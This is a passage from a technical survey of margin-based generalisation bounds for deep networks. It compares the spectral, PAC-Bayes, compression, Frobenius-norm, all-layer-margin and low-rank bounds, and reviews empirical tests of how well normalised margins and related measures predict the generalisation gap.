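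The other open questions concern the proof. One is whether different norms would suit practical networks better. The proof permits other choices because the induction works with any norm that limits how far a layer stretches its inputs, together with any norm for which one can cover the layer. Another is whether a proof could use Rademacher complexity alone, without covers. Telgarsky writes in later notes that it is still unclear how to obtain exactly this bound that way, which he finds "a little eerie".

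Perhaps the most important question is whether an average over the data could replace the worst-case Lipschitz constants. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, but a unit with a negative input does not respond to small changes in that input. On real inputs, a network may stretch distances far less than the product of its spectral norms allows. In the example, the output moves eight times as far as the input only if ReLU maps the direction that the first layer stretches most to the direction that the second layer stretches most, and the same happens between the second and third layers. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that a bound that uses the spectra of a trained network's features can be exponentially sharper than one based on spectral norms.

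## How later margin bounds changed the complexity term

The 2017 theorem multiplies the product of the layers' spectral norms by a correction factor and divides the result by the margin. Researchers first tried other proofs and other norms, but the resulting bounds still contained a product over the layers. They then turned to quantities measured on the training data.

In the formulas below, layer i has spectral norm sᵢ, (2,1) norm bᵢ and Frobenius norm Fᵢ, every input has length at most B, and Õ omits constant and logarithmic factors. The reference matrices are zero unless stated otherwise.

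### Weight noise in place of covers

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar bound without covers. PAC-Bayes theory concerns a classifier that draws its weights at random. Someone fixes a distribution over weights, the prior, before seeing any data. After training, the learner chooses a second distribution, here Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around the learned weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average test error of the random classifier exceeds its average training error by at most

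2√( 2(KL + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second distribution is from the prior. If the prior is the same noise centred on zero, KL equals the squared length of the whole weight vector divided by 2σ². More noise therefore gives a smaller bound, as long as the noisy network still does well on the training set.

The margin then lets us turn the bound for the noisy network into one for the trained network. Suppose that, with probability at least ½, the noise moves each output by less than γ/4 on every possible input. Discarding the draws that move it further at most doubles KL and adds 2. In the remaining draws, the difference between any two outputs changes by less than γ/2. So the noisy network has a margin below γ/2 on any new input the trained network gets wrong, and the trained network has a margin below γ on any training example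 where the noisy network's margin is below γ/2. Since the PAC-Bayes bound connects the noisy network's margins on new data to its margins on the training data, we can bound the trained network's error on new data using the fraction of training examples on which its own margin is below γ.

It remains to find how much noise the margin can absorb. Let the noise in layer i have spectral norm uᵢ, at most sᵢ/L. The perturbation lemma states that the output then moves by at most

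e · B · (∏ sᵢ) · Σ (uᵢ/sᵢ).

The proof goes up through the layers. Each layer stretches the discrepancy it receives by at most (1 + 1/L)sᵢ, and its own noise adds at most uᵢ times the length of the incoming signal. Over L layers the factors of 1 + 1/L multiply to less than e. A Gaussian noise matrix with h rows and columns has a spectral norm of about σ√h, apart from logarithms, so the lemma fixes the largest σ that the margin allows. Substituting that σ into KL gives

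test error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( B (∏ sᵢ) · L √( h Σ (Fᵢ/sᵢ)² ) / (γ√n) ).

The √h comes from the size of a random matrix, and the L comes from dividing the allowed movement among the layers. The product of spectral norms appears because the lemma, like the 2017 proof, assumes that every layer stretches the error as much as it can.

Bartlett and colleagues write that the PAC-Bayes bound "never improves" on theirs, and they derive it from their own theorem using two inequalities. First, the sum of h row lengths is at most √h times the square root of the sum of their squares, so bᵢ ≤ √h Fᵢ. Second, the 2017 correction factor comes from the best division of the error among the layers, so it is at most L√(Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)²), the factor for equal shares. Together, these inequalities show that the PAC-Bayes correction factor is at least as large as the 2017 one.

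The two factors are equal when all units have incoming weight vectors of the same length and all layers have the same norms. The three-layer example has spectral norms of 2 and (2,1) norms of 20. If each layer has 100 units with weight vectors of length 0.2, each Frobenius norm is 2 and both correction factors are 52. Adding 900 units with zero weights to each layer leaves the 2017 factor at 52 but raises the PAC-Bayes factor to 164.

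This comparison leaves out constants, which favour the PAC-Bayes bound. In the 100-unit version of the example, the PAC-Bayes proof gives about 590 with every constant kept, while the 2017 formula with fixed norm limits gives about 7,700.

The bound in the 2017 preprint by Bartlett and colleagues used the sum of absolute weights. The PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues was smaller for dense weight matrices and larger for extremely sparse ones. After Bartlett and colleagues switched to the (2,1) norm, Neyshabur and colleagues accepted that the revised bound was strictly better than their own.

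They also compared their bound with parameter counting. Even in the most favourable case, where B∏sᵢ/γ is about 1, their bound improves on the VC bound only if Fᵢ is much smaller than √(h/L) · sᵢ. Fᵢ cannot exceed √h · sᵢ, and for a random matrix it is about half of that. So their bound improves on the VC bound only if training has given the weight matrices some structure, such as low rank or groups of similar units.

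### Less explicit dependence on depth

Another family of bounds uses only Frobenius norms. In 2015 Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved a Rademacher complexity bound of order B · 2^L · ∏Fᵢ/√n. The factor 2^L comes from peeling, which bounds the complexity of an L-layer class by the complexity of an (L − 1)-layer class times the norm of the missing layer, and then repeats. Removing the ReLU multiplies the bound by 2 at each step.

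Golowich and colleagues peel inside a logarithm. For any λ > 0, the average of a random quantity is at most 1/λ times the logarithm of the average of exp(λ × the quantity). They apply peeling to the exponential. Every layer still contributes a factor of 2, but 2^L now sits inside the logarithm and adds only L ln 2/λ. With the best λ,

Rademacher complexity ≤ B ( √(2 ln 2 · L) + 1 ) ∏ Fᵢ / √n.

For ten layers, the factor of 1,024 becomes 4.7.

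The drawback is that this bound multiplies Frobenius norms, whereas the 2017 bound multiplies spectral norms. A layer of 1,000 units with random weights, scaled so that each unit's weight vector has length about 1, has a spectral norm near 2, a Frobenius norm near 32 and a (2,1) norm near 1,000. The comparison of the two bounds below leaves out constants, logarithms and the common factor B/(γ√n).

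| Layers | Spectral complexity (2017) | √L × product of Frobenius norms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,700 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 21,000 | 55,000 |
| 5 | 180,000 | 71 million |

The Frobenius bound wins for two layers and then falls behind very quickly.

Golowich and colleagues also removed the explicit dependence on depth altogether, under the extra assumption that the product of the layers' Frobenius norms is at most M and the product of their spectral norms is at least Γ. Each layer's ratio of Frobenius norm to spectral norm is at least 1, and the ratios multiply to at most M/Γ. If M/Γ = 100, at least one of the first 50 layers must have a ratio of at most 100^(1/50), or about 1.1. A matrix whose Frobenius norm barely exceeds its spectral norm is close to rank one, so its output lies almost entirely along a single direction.

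Replacing that layer with a rank-one matrix changes the network's output only a little. Everything above the layer then depends on the input through a single number, so the network is a shallow network followed by a function of one variable. Such a function adds little complexity however many layers compute it. The resulting bound does not depend on L, but it falls only as n^(−1/4), again ignoring logarithms. It is smaller than the √(L/n) bound once L exceeds roughly √n, or about 224 layers for 50,000 examples. The same method gives a depth-independent version of the 2017 bound, with an even slower rate of n^(−1/8) when one controls Frobenius norms.

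These results are independent of network size only if the products of norms stay bounded as the network grows, an assumption that Golowich and colleagues call "quite restrictive in practice". If every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, the bound grows as 2^L regardless of the explicit factor. They also proved that networks with bounded Frobenius norms can have a Rademacher complexity of order B∏Fᵢ/√n, so the product is unavoidable here, as it is for spectral norms.

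Later work reduced the number of Frobenius norms in the complexity term. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a width-independent bound that uses the Frobenius norm of the first layer only and the spectral norms of the others. The bound builds on a result for linear predictors, in which the number of examples needed grows exponentially in the square of the ratio of the norm limit to the desired accuracy.

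### Why products of norms grow exponentially with depth

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trace the growth to the starting weights in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, a separate paper from their impossibility proof. With the usual scaling, a random h × h matrix has a spectral norm near 2, whatever its width h, and a Frobenius norm near √h. SGD does not move the weights far from their starting values, so the trained layers have similar norms. Over L layers, the product of spectral norms is then about 2^L and the product of Frobenius norms about h^(L/2).

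A random matrix of this kind stretches a few directions by a factor near 2 but leaves the length of a typical vector roughly unchanged. ReLU then removes about half of the squared length. Over ten such layers, a typical signal shrinks by a factor of about 32, while the product of spectral norms allows it to grow by a factor of 1,024. The margin is a difference between outputs, so it shrinks too. At initialisation, the ratio of the norm product to the size of the output is therefore already around 30,000 for ten layers, and it increases by a factor of about 2.8 with each further layer.

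Training moves the signals partway towards the directions that the next layer stretches most, but a bound that uses only norms cannot measure how far they move.

### Measuring stability on the training data

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, started from an experiment in which they trained VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and injected Gaussian noise into one layer at a time. The noise was 10% as long as the signal. The relative error fell rapidly as the noise passed through the later layers, whereas in a worst-case analysis it would grow.

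They turn this stability into a bound by compression. Suppose a simpler network g, described by q numbers that can each take r values, reproduces the outputs of the trained network to within γ on every training input. There are only r^q such networks, so the argument for finite classes applies, and with high probability

test error of g ≤ (fraction of training examples on which the trained network has margin at most γ) + O( √( q ln r / n ) ).

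The compression uses random matrices of +1s and −1s, fixed before training. For each layer, the algorithm stores only the inner products of the weight matrix with k of these matrices, and rebuilds an approximate weight matrix from them. The resulting error behaves like Gaussian noise. If the later layers damp such noise, k can be small.

The main measure of damping is the layer cushion μᵢ. To find it, take each training input, divide the length of the layer's output by the layer's Frobenius norm times the length of its incoming signal, and keep the smallest ratio. A second quantity, the interlayer cushion νᵢ, does the same for the whole stretch of network from layer i to each later layer, and by definition never exceeds 1/√h. The bound is

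Õ( √( c²L² · max‖f(x)‖² · Σ 1/(μᵢ²νᵢ²) / (γ²n) ) ),

where max‖f(x)‖ is the length of the longest output on the training set and c measures how much ReLU shortens the signals. Each term of the sum acts as the layer's effective number of parameters. A random matrix has a cushion of about 1/√h, so its effective number is at least about h², which is simply the number of its weights. If the signal lies along a few strongly stretched directions, the cushion is larger and the effective number can fall towards h.

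The same argument also yields the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues. We remove from each weight matrix the directions that it stretches only weakly, choosing the cut-off so that the total error stays below γ even under worst-case propagation. The number of directions left in layer i is then proportional to the stable rank, (Fᵢ/sᵢ)². The sum of (Fᵢ/sᵢ)² in their formula is therefore also an effective parameter count, with worst-case norms in place of measured damping.

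The guarantee of Arora and colleagues covers only the compressed network. The compressed and original networks have similar outputs on the training inputs, but the proof does not establish this for new inputs. The version with worst-case norms avoids this problem because its error estimate holds for every input. Arora and colleagues left the gap for future work, and Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues later extended the bound to the original network in *Compression Implies Generalization* (2021).

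### Stability bounds for the trained network itself

Nagarajan and Kolter had already approached the same gap through PAC-Bayes. Neyshabur and colleagues required noise that is harmless on all inputs at once, which forces a worst-case analysis. Nagarajan and Kolter require only that most draws of the noise are harmless for each given input. This holds for inputs that satisfy conditions such as hidden-layer signals with small norms and small Jacobians. The Jacobian between two layers is the matrix that describes how small changes in the earlier layer alter the later one. One can check these conditions on the training data, but assuming them on test data would be circular.

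Their proof carries the conditions over to new data one at a time. It starts with the lowest layer, whose condition is stable under noise and so generalises by a PAC-Bayes argument. Given that the first condition holds on most new inputs, the second is stable too, and so on up to the margin. The number of conditions grows with depth, which costs a factor of L. The final bound is

Õ( L ‖W − Z‖ · √h · (measured terms) / √n ),

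where ‖W − Z‖ is the distance of all the weights from their random starting values and the largest of the measured terms counts. It holds for the original ReLU network and contains no product of spectral norms.

On networks 40 units wide, trained on MNIST at various depths, most of the measured terms lay between 1 and 100 and grew exponentially with depth L over this range, as 1.57^L. The comparable spectral-norm term grew faster, as 2.15^L, and reached between 1,000 and 100,000.

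One measured term makes the bound very large. The proof requires that no ReLU unit switch on or off under the noise, but a unit whose input is near zero can switch under tiny noise. The bound is therefore inversely proportional to the smallest absolute input to any unit on any training example. Ignoring the worst 5% of training examples reduced this term to about 10,000, and ignoring half of the units in each layer reduced it to about 100, but the theorem does not permit either. With the full term included, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the 2017 bound in the shallower networks and became smaller only at 28 layers. Even the more favourable versions are far from a usable guarantee.

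Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, returned to covering arguments. The function class must be fixed before seeing the data, but the class of networks that are stable on the training set depends on the data. Wei and Ma therefore build the stability condition into the loss. Their augmented loss equals the ordinary loss when an input produces signals and Jacobians below chosen limits, and rises smoothly to 1 when any of them is too large. It is never below the ordinary loss, and the two are equal on the training set if every training example is within the limits. The augmented loss cannot change quickly anywhere because it has already risen to 1 wherever the network is unstable, so the layer-by-layer covering proof works without the product of worst-case norms.

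The first version of this idea failed, because the limits on the Jacobians are themselves functions of the hidden layers and could change quickly. Limiting the Jacobian between every pair of layers solved the problem. Let t be the length of the longest signal in any layer and J the largest spectral norm of any of these Jacobians, both on the training data, with t and J at least 1. The part of the bound that depends on the margin is

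Õ( t J ( 1 + Σ bᵢ^(2/3) )^(3/2) / (γ√n) ).

Here t and J replace the factor B∏sᵢ in the 2017 bound. Other terms contain J² and L³ and do not shrink as the margin grows. The theorem holds for the trained network, but it requires smooth activation functions and is not invariant to rescaling the weights. For ReLU networks, the same technique brings back the dependence on small unit inputs.

Wei and Ma measured the products of signal lengths and Jacobian norms, divided by the margin, on a 16-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The largest values were far higher without batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network during training. Penalising the Jacobians during training also improved test accuracy. These results support the choice of quantities, but they do not make the bound itself small.

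### The all-layer margin

Wei and Ma's second proposal, in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (2019), changes the margin as well as the complexity term. The ordinary margin measures how far the output is from a mistake, while their all-layer margin measures how much the layers' outputs must be disturbed to cause one. Each layer i has a vector δᵢ, which is multiplied by the length of the signal entering the layer and added to the layer's output. The all-layer margin m of an example is the smallest value of √(Σ‖δᵢ‖²) that makes the network misclassify it. For a network with a single linear layer, this is the ordinary margin divided by the input length, up to a factor of √2.

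Suppose the logarithm of the cover size for layer i at scale ε is at most Cᵢ²/ε², as it is for layers with limited norms. Then, with high probability, every network with zero training error satisfies

test error ≤ Õ( (Σ Cᵢ/√n) × √(average of 1/m² over the training set) ),

plus a small term of order 1/n.

The proof is much shorter than the earlier ones because it does not have to track how errors propagate through the network. Replacing layer i with a nearby layer from its cover has the same effect as adding a small δᵢ at that layer. The all-layer margin already measures perturbations there, so it changes by no more than the size of the replacement errors. The logarithms of the layers' cover sizes then add.

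The bound also averages 1/m² over the training examples. If one example in a thousand has m = 0.01 and the rest have m = 1, the square root of this average is about 3.3, whereas a bound based on the worst example would have 100 in its place. A more general version of the bound falls faster than 1/√n when the margins are large enough.

The formula no longer depends exponentially on depth, but the all-layer margin may still be tiny in a deep network. For smooth activations, Wei and Ma show that 1/m is at most a polynomial in the Jacobian norms, the signal lengths and the inverse of the output margin, so it stays moderate if those do. Their version for ReLU networks avoids dividing by small unit inputs. A training method that increases the all-layer margin improved test accuracy on CIFAR images over strong baselines. As with the Jacobian penalty, this improvement is indirect evidence that the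 all-layer margin matters for generalisation.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image. With 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels, it has 36,864 adjustable weights. On a 32 × 32 grid, the layer's full matrix has more than four billion entries, nearly all zero, and repeats each filter 1,024 times. The (2,1) norm adds up all the repetitions, so the 2017 correction factor grows with the image size even though the number of weights does not.

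Arora and colleagues adapted compression to convolutional layers. Compressing each copy of a filter separately would multiply the number of parameters by the number of positions. Reusing one compressed filter at every position would correlate the errors, so they would no longer behave like Gaussian noise. They instead used a set of compressed filters in which any p are independent of one another. This takes p times as many parameters as a single compressed filter, but p grows only logarithmically.

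They computed the effective number of parameters for the VGG-19 network, which had reached 92.45% accuracy on held-out images. Some of the layers they report are:

| Layer | Effective parameters | Actual parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 644,654 | 147,456 | 437% |
| 6 | 3,457,882 | 589,824 | 586% |
| 9 | 36,921 | 1,179,648 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 22,735 | 2,359,296 | 1.0% |

The later layers, which hold most of the weights, compress to a few per cent of their size, but the method gives layers 4 and 6 more effective parameters than they have weights. Those two layers alone have about 4.1 million effective parameters for 50,000 training images, so the bound stays above 1 even without its constants. It was still a large improvement on the 2017 formula, which Arora and colleagues found gave a complexity of about 10¹⁵ on the same network, far more than the VC dimension. The other norm-based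 bounds did worse than the 2017 formula.

Long and Sedghi (2019) proved bounds for convolutional networks that, as Wei and Ma summarise them, scale with the number of parameters and the distance of the weights from initialisation. Counting parameters loosens the bound less here than in a fully connected network, because a filter's weights count once, however many positions the filter covers. Ledent, Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2021) used norms instead of parameter counts and proved bounds in which each filter also contributes only once.

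Peeling also has a convolutional version, which replaces the size of the whole image with the size of the patch each filter covers. But Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) note in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* that the patch sizes multiply across layers. The bound therefore still grows exponentially with depth unless each filter covers only a single position.

### Low rank and shaped noise

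The main result of that 2025 paper concerns the structure that norm bounds need to improve on parameter counting. Deep networks trained with gradient methods tend to develop weight matrices of approximately low rank, partly because of weight decay. In a deep network without nonlinearities, penalising the squared weights of all L layers is equivalent to penalising the sum of the singular values of the overall matrix, each raised to the power 2/L. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions. As L grows, 2/L approaches zero and the sum approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank.

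Ledent and colleagues use the same kind of sum, with a power p between 0 and 2 that can differ from layer to layer. For layers of equal width h, and treating the margin as a constant, their bound for fully connected networks is Õ(√(L/n × the sum over layers of Tᵢ)), with

Tᵢ = (B∏sⱼ)^(2p/(p+2)) × (Σₖ (τₖ/sᵢ)^p)^(2/(p+2)) × (2h)^(1+p/(p+2)),

where τₖ are the singular values of layer i. At p = 0 the product of norms has exponent zero and disappears, and Tᵢ is the rank times 2h, close to the number of weights needed to describe a matrix of that rank. Larger p tolerates many small singular values but gives more weight to the product. The bound holds for all choices of p at once, so one can pick the best after training.

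For a matrix of rank r, the number of examples required at p = 0 is of order L²hr. With 50,000 examples and five layers of 1,000 units, each layer of rank 10, the bound is about 2.2 before constants and logarithms, compared with 22 at full rank. It would fall below 1, as it must to give a guarantee, only if every layer had rank 1. An extension uses augmented losses of the Wei and Ma type to replace part of the product with measured signal lengths. The paper also points to recent norm-based bounds for transformers, the architecture of most language models.

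Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, revise the noise argument of Neyshabur and colleagues by changing the shape of the noise. The 2017 proof adds equal noise to every weight, but some weights affect the output far more than others. Suppose a model has one weight with sensitivity 10 and 99 weights with sensitivity 0.1, every weight has the value 1, and the variance of the output has a fixed limit. If the prior has the same shape as the noise, putting more noise on the insensitive weights reduces the KL divergence by a factor of about 25 compared with equal noise.

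Yi and colleagues describe these differences with a sensitivity matrix and solve for the noise that minimises the KL divergence. Different assumptions about the matrix suit different architectures, including residual and convolutional ones. Several earlier PAC-Bayes bounds are special cases of this framework, and others become strictly tighter. However, the framework keeps the 2017 margin lemma, so the noise must still have little effect on the output for every possible input. This requirement originally introduced the product of spectral norms.

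The table compares the main margin bounds for fully connected networks. It shows only their explicit dependence on width and depth, but the norms and measured quantities in the bounds may also grow with the network.

| Bound | Norms or measured quantities | Width and depth | Holds for the trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | Spectral and (2,1) norms | Product over layers; correction factor at least L^(3/2); width only in a logarithm | Yes |
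| Neyshabur and colleagues | Spectral and Frobenius norms | Product over layers, times L√h and a sum over layers | Yes |
| Golowich and colleagues | Frobenius norms | Product over layers, times √L; no width | Yes |
| Arora and colleagues | Cushions and output lengths on the training data | L times a sum over layers; width through the cushions | No, only for the compressed network; Grønlund and colleagues extend it |
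| Nagarajan and Kolter, PAC-Bayes | Distance from initialisation; signals, Jacobians and smallest unit input on the training data | L√h times measured terms | Yes |
| Wei and Ma, augmented loss | (2,1) norms and sums of absolute weights; signals and Jacobians on the training data | Polynomial in L; no width | Yes, with smooth activations |
| Wei and Ma, all-layer margin | All-layer margin on the training data; complexity of each layer | Sum over layers; width through the layers' complexities | Yes, with zero training error |
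| Ledent and colleagues | Spectral norms and powers of singular values | L√(h × rank) at p = 0; a growing share of the product for larger p | Yes |
| Yi and colleagues | Weight norms and a sensitivity matrix | Varies with the structure assumed | Yes |

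## Whether normalised margins track test error in trained networks

Most of the bounds compared above are vacuous for trained networks, so researchers have tested the weaker claim that the quantities inside the bounds rise and fall with the measured gap. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) explains that this test is still informative because it considers only the order in which a bound ranks networks, and multiplying the bound by a constant does not change that order. The factor of about 5,900 from constants and logarithms in the three-layer example is the same for every network with the same W and n, so it cannot affect their ranking.

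A correct theorem can still rank networks in the wrong order. Suppose two networks have generalisation gaps of 0.05 and 0.10, and a theorem bounds them by 900 and 300. Both bounds hold, but the network with the smaller gap has the larger bound. A poor correlation between bounds and gaps therefore does not refute a theorem, though it counts against using the theorem to explain why one network generalises better than another.

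### AlexNet on real and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues tested their normalisation on AlexNet. They trained it using plain SGD with a step size of 0.01, without weight decay, batch normalisation or any other regularisation, and used the same settings for every dataset. On CIFAR-10, the raw training margins looked much the same for true and random labels, but the normalised margins were smaller for random labels. The theorem's bound at a given normalised margin is smaller when fewer examples fall below that margin, so they read the plots as a comparison of difficulty.

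Results on the other datasets were mostly as expected. MNIST, on which many methods reach a test error of about 1%, had far larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10. MNIST with random labels had slightly smaller margins than CIFAR-10 with random labels. By this measure, CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, looked as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. That result is harder to interpret, because a network trained on random labels has learned nothing that transfers to test data, while Bartlett and colleagues report a large test error on CIFAR-100 but give no figure.

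The product of spectral norms and the generalisation gap were both larger for random labels, but during training the product kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margins removed this growth, and the distribution of normalised margins stabilised even though the weights kept changing. Weight decay hardly changed the distribution, which is consistent with its small effect on test error.

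These experiments changed the data but kept the network and training method fixed, and they show that the normalised margin responds to the difficulty of the task. But random labels are an extreme case, with a gap near 0.9, and someone choosing between two networks for the same images needs a measure that can distinguish a gap of 0.10 from one of 0.14. The experiments also provide little evidence about the correction factor, because replacing the norm inside it barely changed the results.

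### Predicting the gap from margins at several layers

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, set out to predict the generalization gap for many networks. They measure margins as distances, both at the input and at layers inside the network. At each chosen layer, they subtract the largest other output from the output for the correct class, then divide by the length of that difference's gradient with respect to the layer's activations. The result approximates how far the activations would have to move before the two classes tied. They then divide by the overall spread of the layer's activations across the training set, so that rescaling the layer doesn't change the margin.

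Five statistics (the median, the two quartiles and two limits for outliers) summarise the distribution at each layer, giving 20 numbers per network across the input and three hidden layers. A linear regression then predicts the gap from the logarithms of these numbers. The table gives the adjusted R², the share of the variation in the gap that the regression explains, with a penalty for the number of predictors. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression to the spectrally normalised output margins of the 2017 paper.

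| Networks | Range of gaps | Four layers | Best single layer | Spectrally normalised output margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 nine-layer convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 1% to 35% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 216 ResNets with 32 layers, CIFAR-10 | 6% to 13.5% | 0.87 | 0.44 | not computed |
| 324 ResNets with 32 layers, CIFAR-100 | 1% to 75% | 0.97 | 0.95 | not computed |

The ResNet comparison leaves out the 2017 margins because the bound would need carefully designed reference matrices for those networks. For convolutional networks not used to fit the regression, R² was 0.90 using margins from four layers and 0.70 using the 2017 margins. The typical prediction errors were about 4 and 6 percentage points, respectively.

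So output margins with spectral normalisation help predict the generalisation gap, and hidden-layer margins help more. The normalisation mattered less than the AlexNet plots might suggest. Without dividing by the spread of the signals, the four-layer regression still reached 0.89, 0.82 and 0.95 on the three pools.

The regression predicts the gap but does not bound it. Its 21 coefficients come from the measured gaps of other networks, so it relies on test data, and Jiang and colleagues fitted it separately to each pool. They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2017 margins, because upper bounds are not derived to minimise prediction error. Some of the variation in the gap was also probably easy to detect, because the convolutional pool included networks trained with 20% of the labels corrupted and networks with such strong weight regularisation that their training accuracy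 fell.

*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) reports on 100 convolutional networks that differ only in the size of their random initial weights. Networks with larger initial weights had higher test error and smaller normalised margins after training, and the area under the sorted margin curve predicted relative test performance. Because only one setting varied, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the margins from other effects of the initial weights.

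### Ranking thousands of networks

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures in a more controlled experiment. The study varied seven training choices: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Three settings of each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and repeated runs and a second image dataset brought the total above 10,000. Training stopped at the same low loss for every network, because otherwise the training loss alone would have predicted much of the gap between training and test error.

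The basic score is Kendall's rank correlation τ, which is the fraction of pairs of networks in the right order minus the fraction in the wrong order. A pair is in the right order if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap. For example, if three networks have gaps of 5%, 8% and 12% and a measure gives them 40, 70 and 60, two of the three pairs are in the right order and τ is 1/3. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and a random one about 0.

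A single τ over all the networks can mislead, because a measure that captured only depth, and was random otherwise, would score 0.362. So Jiang and colleagues also compute τ within small groups of networks that differ in one training choice. They average these values for each choice and then over the seven choices, and call the result Ψ. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of 0.11. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, with the average τ for groups whose networks differ only in depth or only in learning rate.

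| Measure | τ, all networks | Ψ | Only depth varies | Only learning rate varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound, similar to the 2017 theorem | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.665 |
| Product of spectral norms over margin | −0.570 | −0.456 | −0.907 | −0.702 |
| Product of Frobenius norms over margin | −0.295 | 0.130 | −0.907 | 0.579 |
| Path norm over margin | 0.374 | 0.305 | 0.922 | 0.148 |
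| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 | 0 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.762 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 | 0.536 |

The spectral bound put only about 23% of the pairs in the right order, so reversing its ranking would have beaten most of the other measures. This counts seriously against the 2017 theorem as an explanation. The AlexNet experiments had suggested that spectral complexity rises with difficulty, but across architectures and training settings it moved in the wrong direction for all seven choices.

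Part of the failure comes from multiplying norms over the layers. Deeper networks in this pool nearly always had smaller gaps, while the product of norms grew with depth. Jiang and colleagues also tried versions that sum the same norms, which rank networks of equal depth exactly as the product does. In measures that leave out the margin, this change raised Ψ from 0.117 to 0.378 for Frobenius norms, but Ψ stayed negative for spectral norms, rising from −0.482 to −0.223. The spectral norms were also larger in networks trained with more dropout or a higher learning rate, and those networks had smaller gaps.

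Dividing the product of spectral norms by the margin made little difference, moving Ψ from −0.482 to −0.456. For the inverse margin alone, the main text gives a Ψ of 0.121 and the appendix gives −0.121, so its sign is unclear. The margin here is the tenth percentile of the training margins at the output, so the comparison leaves out the hidden-layer margins that did best in the 2018 study.

The sharpness measures did best. Sharpness describes how easily a change in the weights damages the fit to the training data. Jiang and colleagues look for the largest perturbation that keeps the training error at or below 10%, and count a network as sharp if that perturbation is small. The most successful version scales the perturbation to the size of each weight. The largest allowed perturbation resembles the tolerable noise in the PAC-Bayes margin proof of Neyshabur and colleagues, but it is found by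 experiment on the training set. The path norm, which adds up contributions along all paths from input to output, was the best of the norm-based measures in the table.

The study covered fairly small convolutional networks trained on two image datasets without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images).

### Averages that hide failures

Because Ψ is an average, a measure can score well on it while failing completely in some situations. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory of generalisation should hold in every setting it claims to cover, so they judge each measure by its worst case.

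Their test compares pairs of settings that differ in one choice, such as a depth of 2 and a depth of 3. They call each pair of settings an environment. They train ten networks with different random seeds in each setting, which gives 100 pairs of networks per environment. The sign-error is the fraction of these pairs for which the measure predicts the wrong direction for the change in the gap. Random guessing would give a sign-error of about 0.5. The robust sign-error is the largest sign-error over all environments. If a measure is always right in nine of ten environments and always wrong in the other, its average sign-error is 0.1 and its robust sign-error is 1.

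They also discard comparisons where the difference in the gap is too small to distinguish from test-set sampling error. This matters most for width. Only 328 of the 4,000 environments that varied it remained, because the networks had so many spare weights that widening them barely changed the gap. In a study without this filter, any average score for width is therefore partly noise.

Dziugaite and colleagues evaluated 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a dataset of photographed house numbers). Every measure was wrong every time in at least one environment, so none had a robust sign-error better than chance. When only the depth changed, many measures failed in most environments, although a few PAC-Bayes measures did better in some. Norm-based measures best predicted the effect of the learning rate. Most measures also predicted the effect of more training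 data, though some Frobenius-norm bounds did not.

The worst case is a severe standard because a measure can fail it on one odd environment. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also report the 90th percentile and look for families of environments where a measure is reliable. On SVHN alone, some measures were quite robust over 90% of the environments. The two studies also differ on depth in CIFAR-10. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues found measures that predicted the effect of depth well, whereas no measure in the later study did much better than a coin flip on average. Most of the networks in the 2019 study used dropout, and those in the later study did not. In both studies, spectral measures did poorly on average, while path norms and flatness measures did comparatively well.

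In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), Jiang, Foret and colleagues opened the problem to outside entrants through a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They asked for complexity measures that accurately predict how well trained models generalise, hoping that a robust and general one would point to better bounds. *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021) is the organisers' account of it. One set of entrants used the networks' internal representations in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020).

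The scores used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In a forum post titled *explain the baseline behavior*, a participant ran the organisers' sharpness baseline on the two public sets of networks and got scores of 0.104 and 0.005. Sharpness measures, which had performed best in the 2019 comparison, could therefore be nearly uninformative on a different collection of networks.

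### Tests from 2025 and 2026

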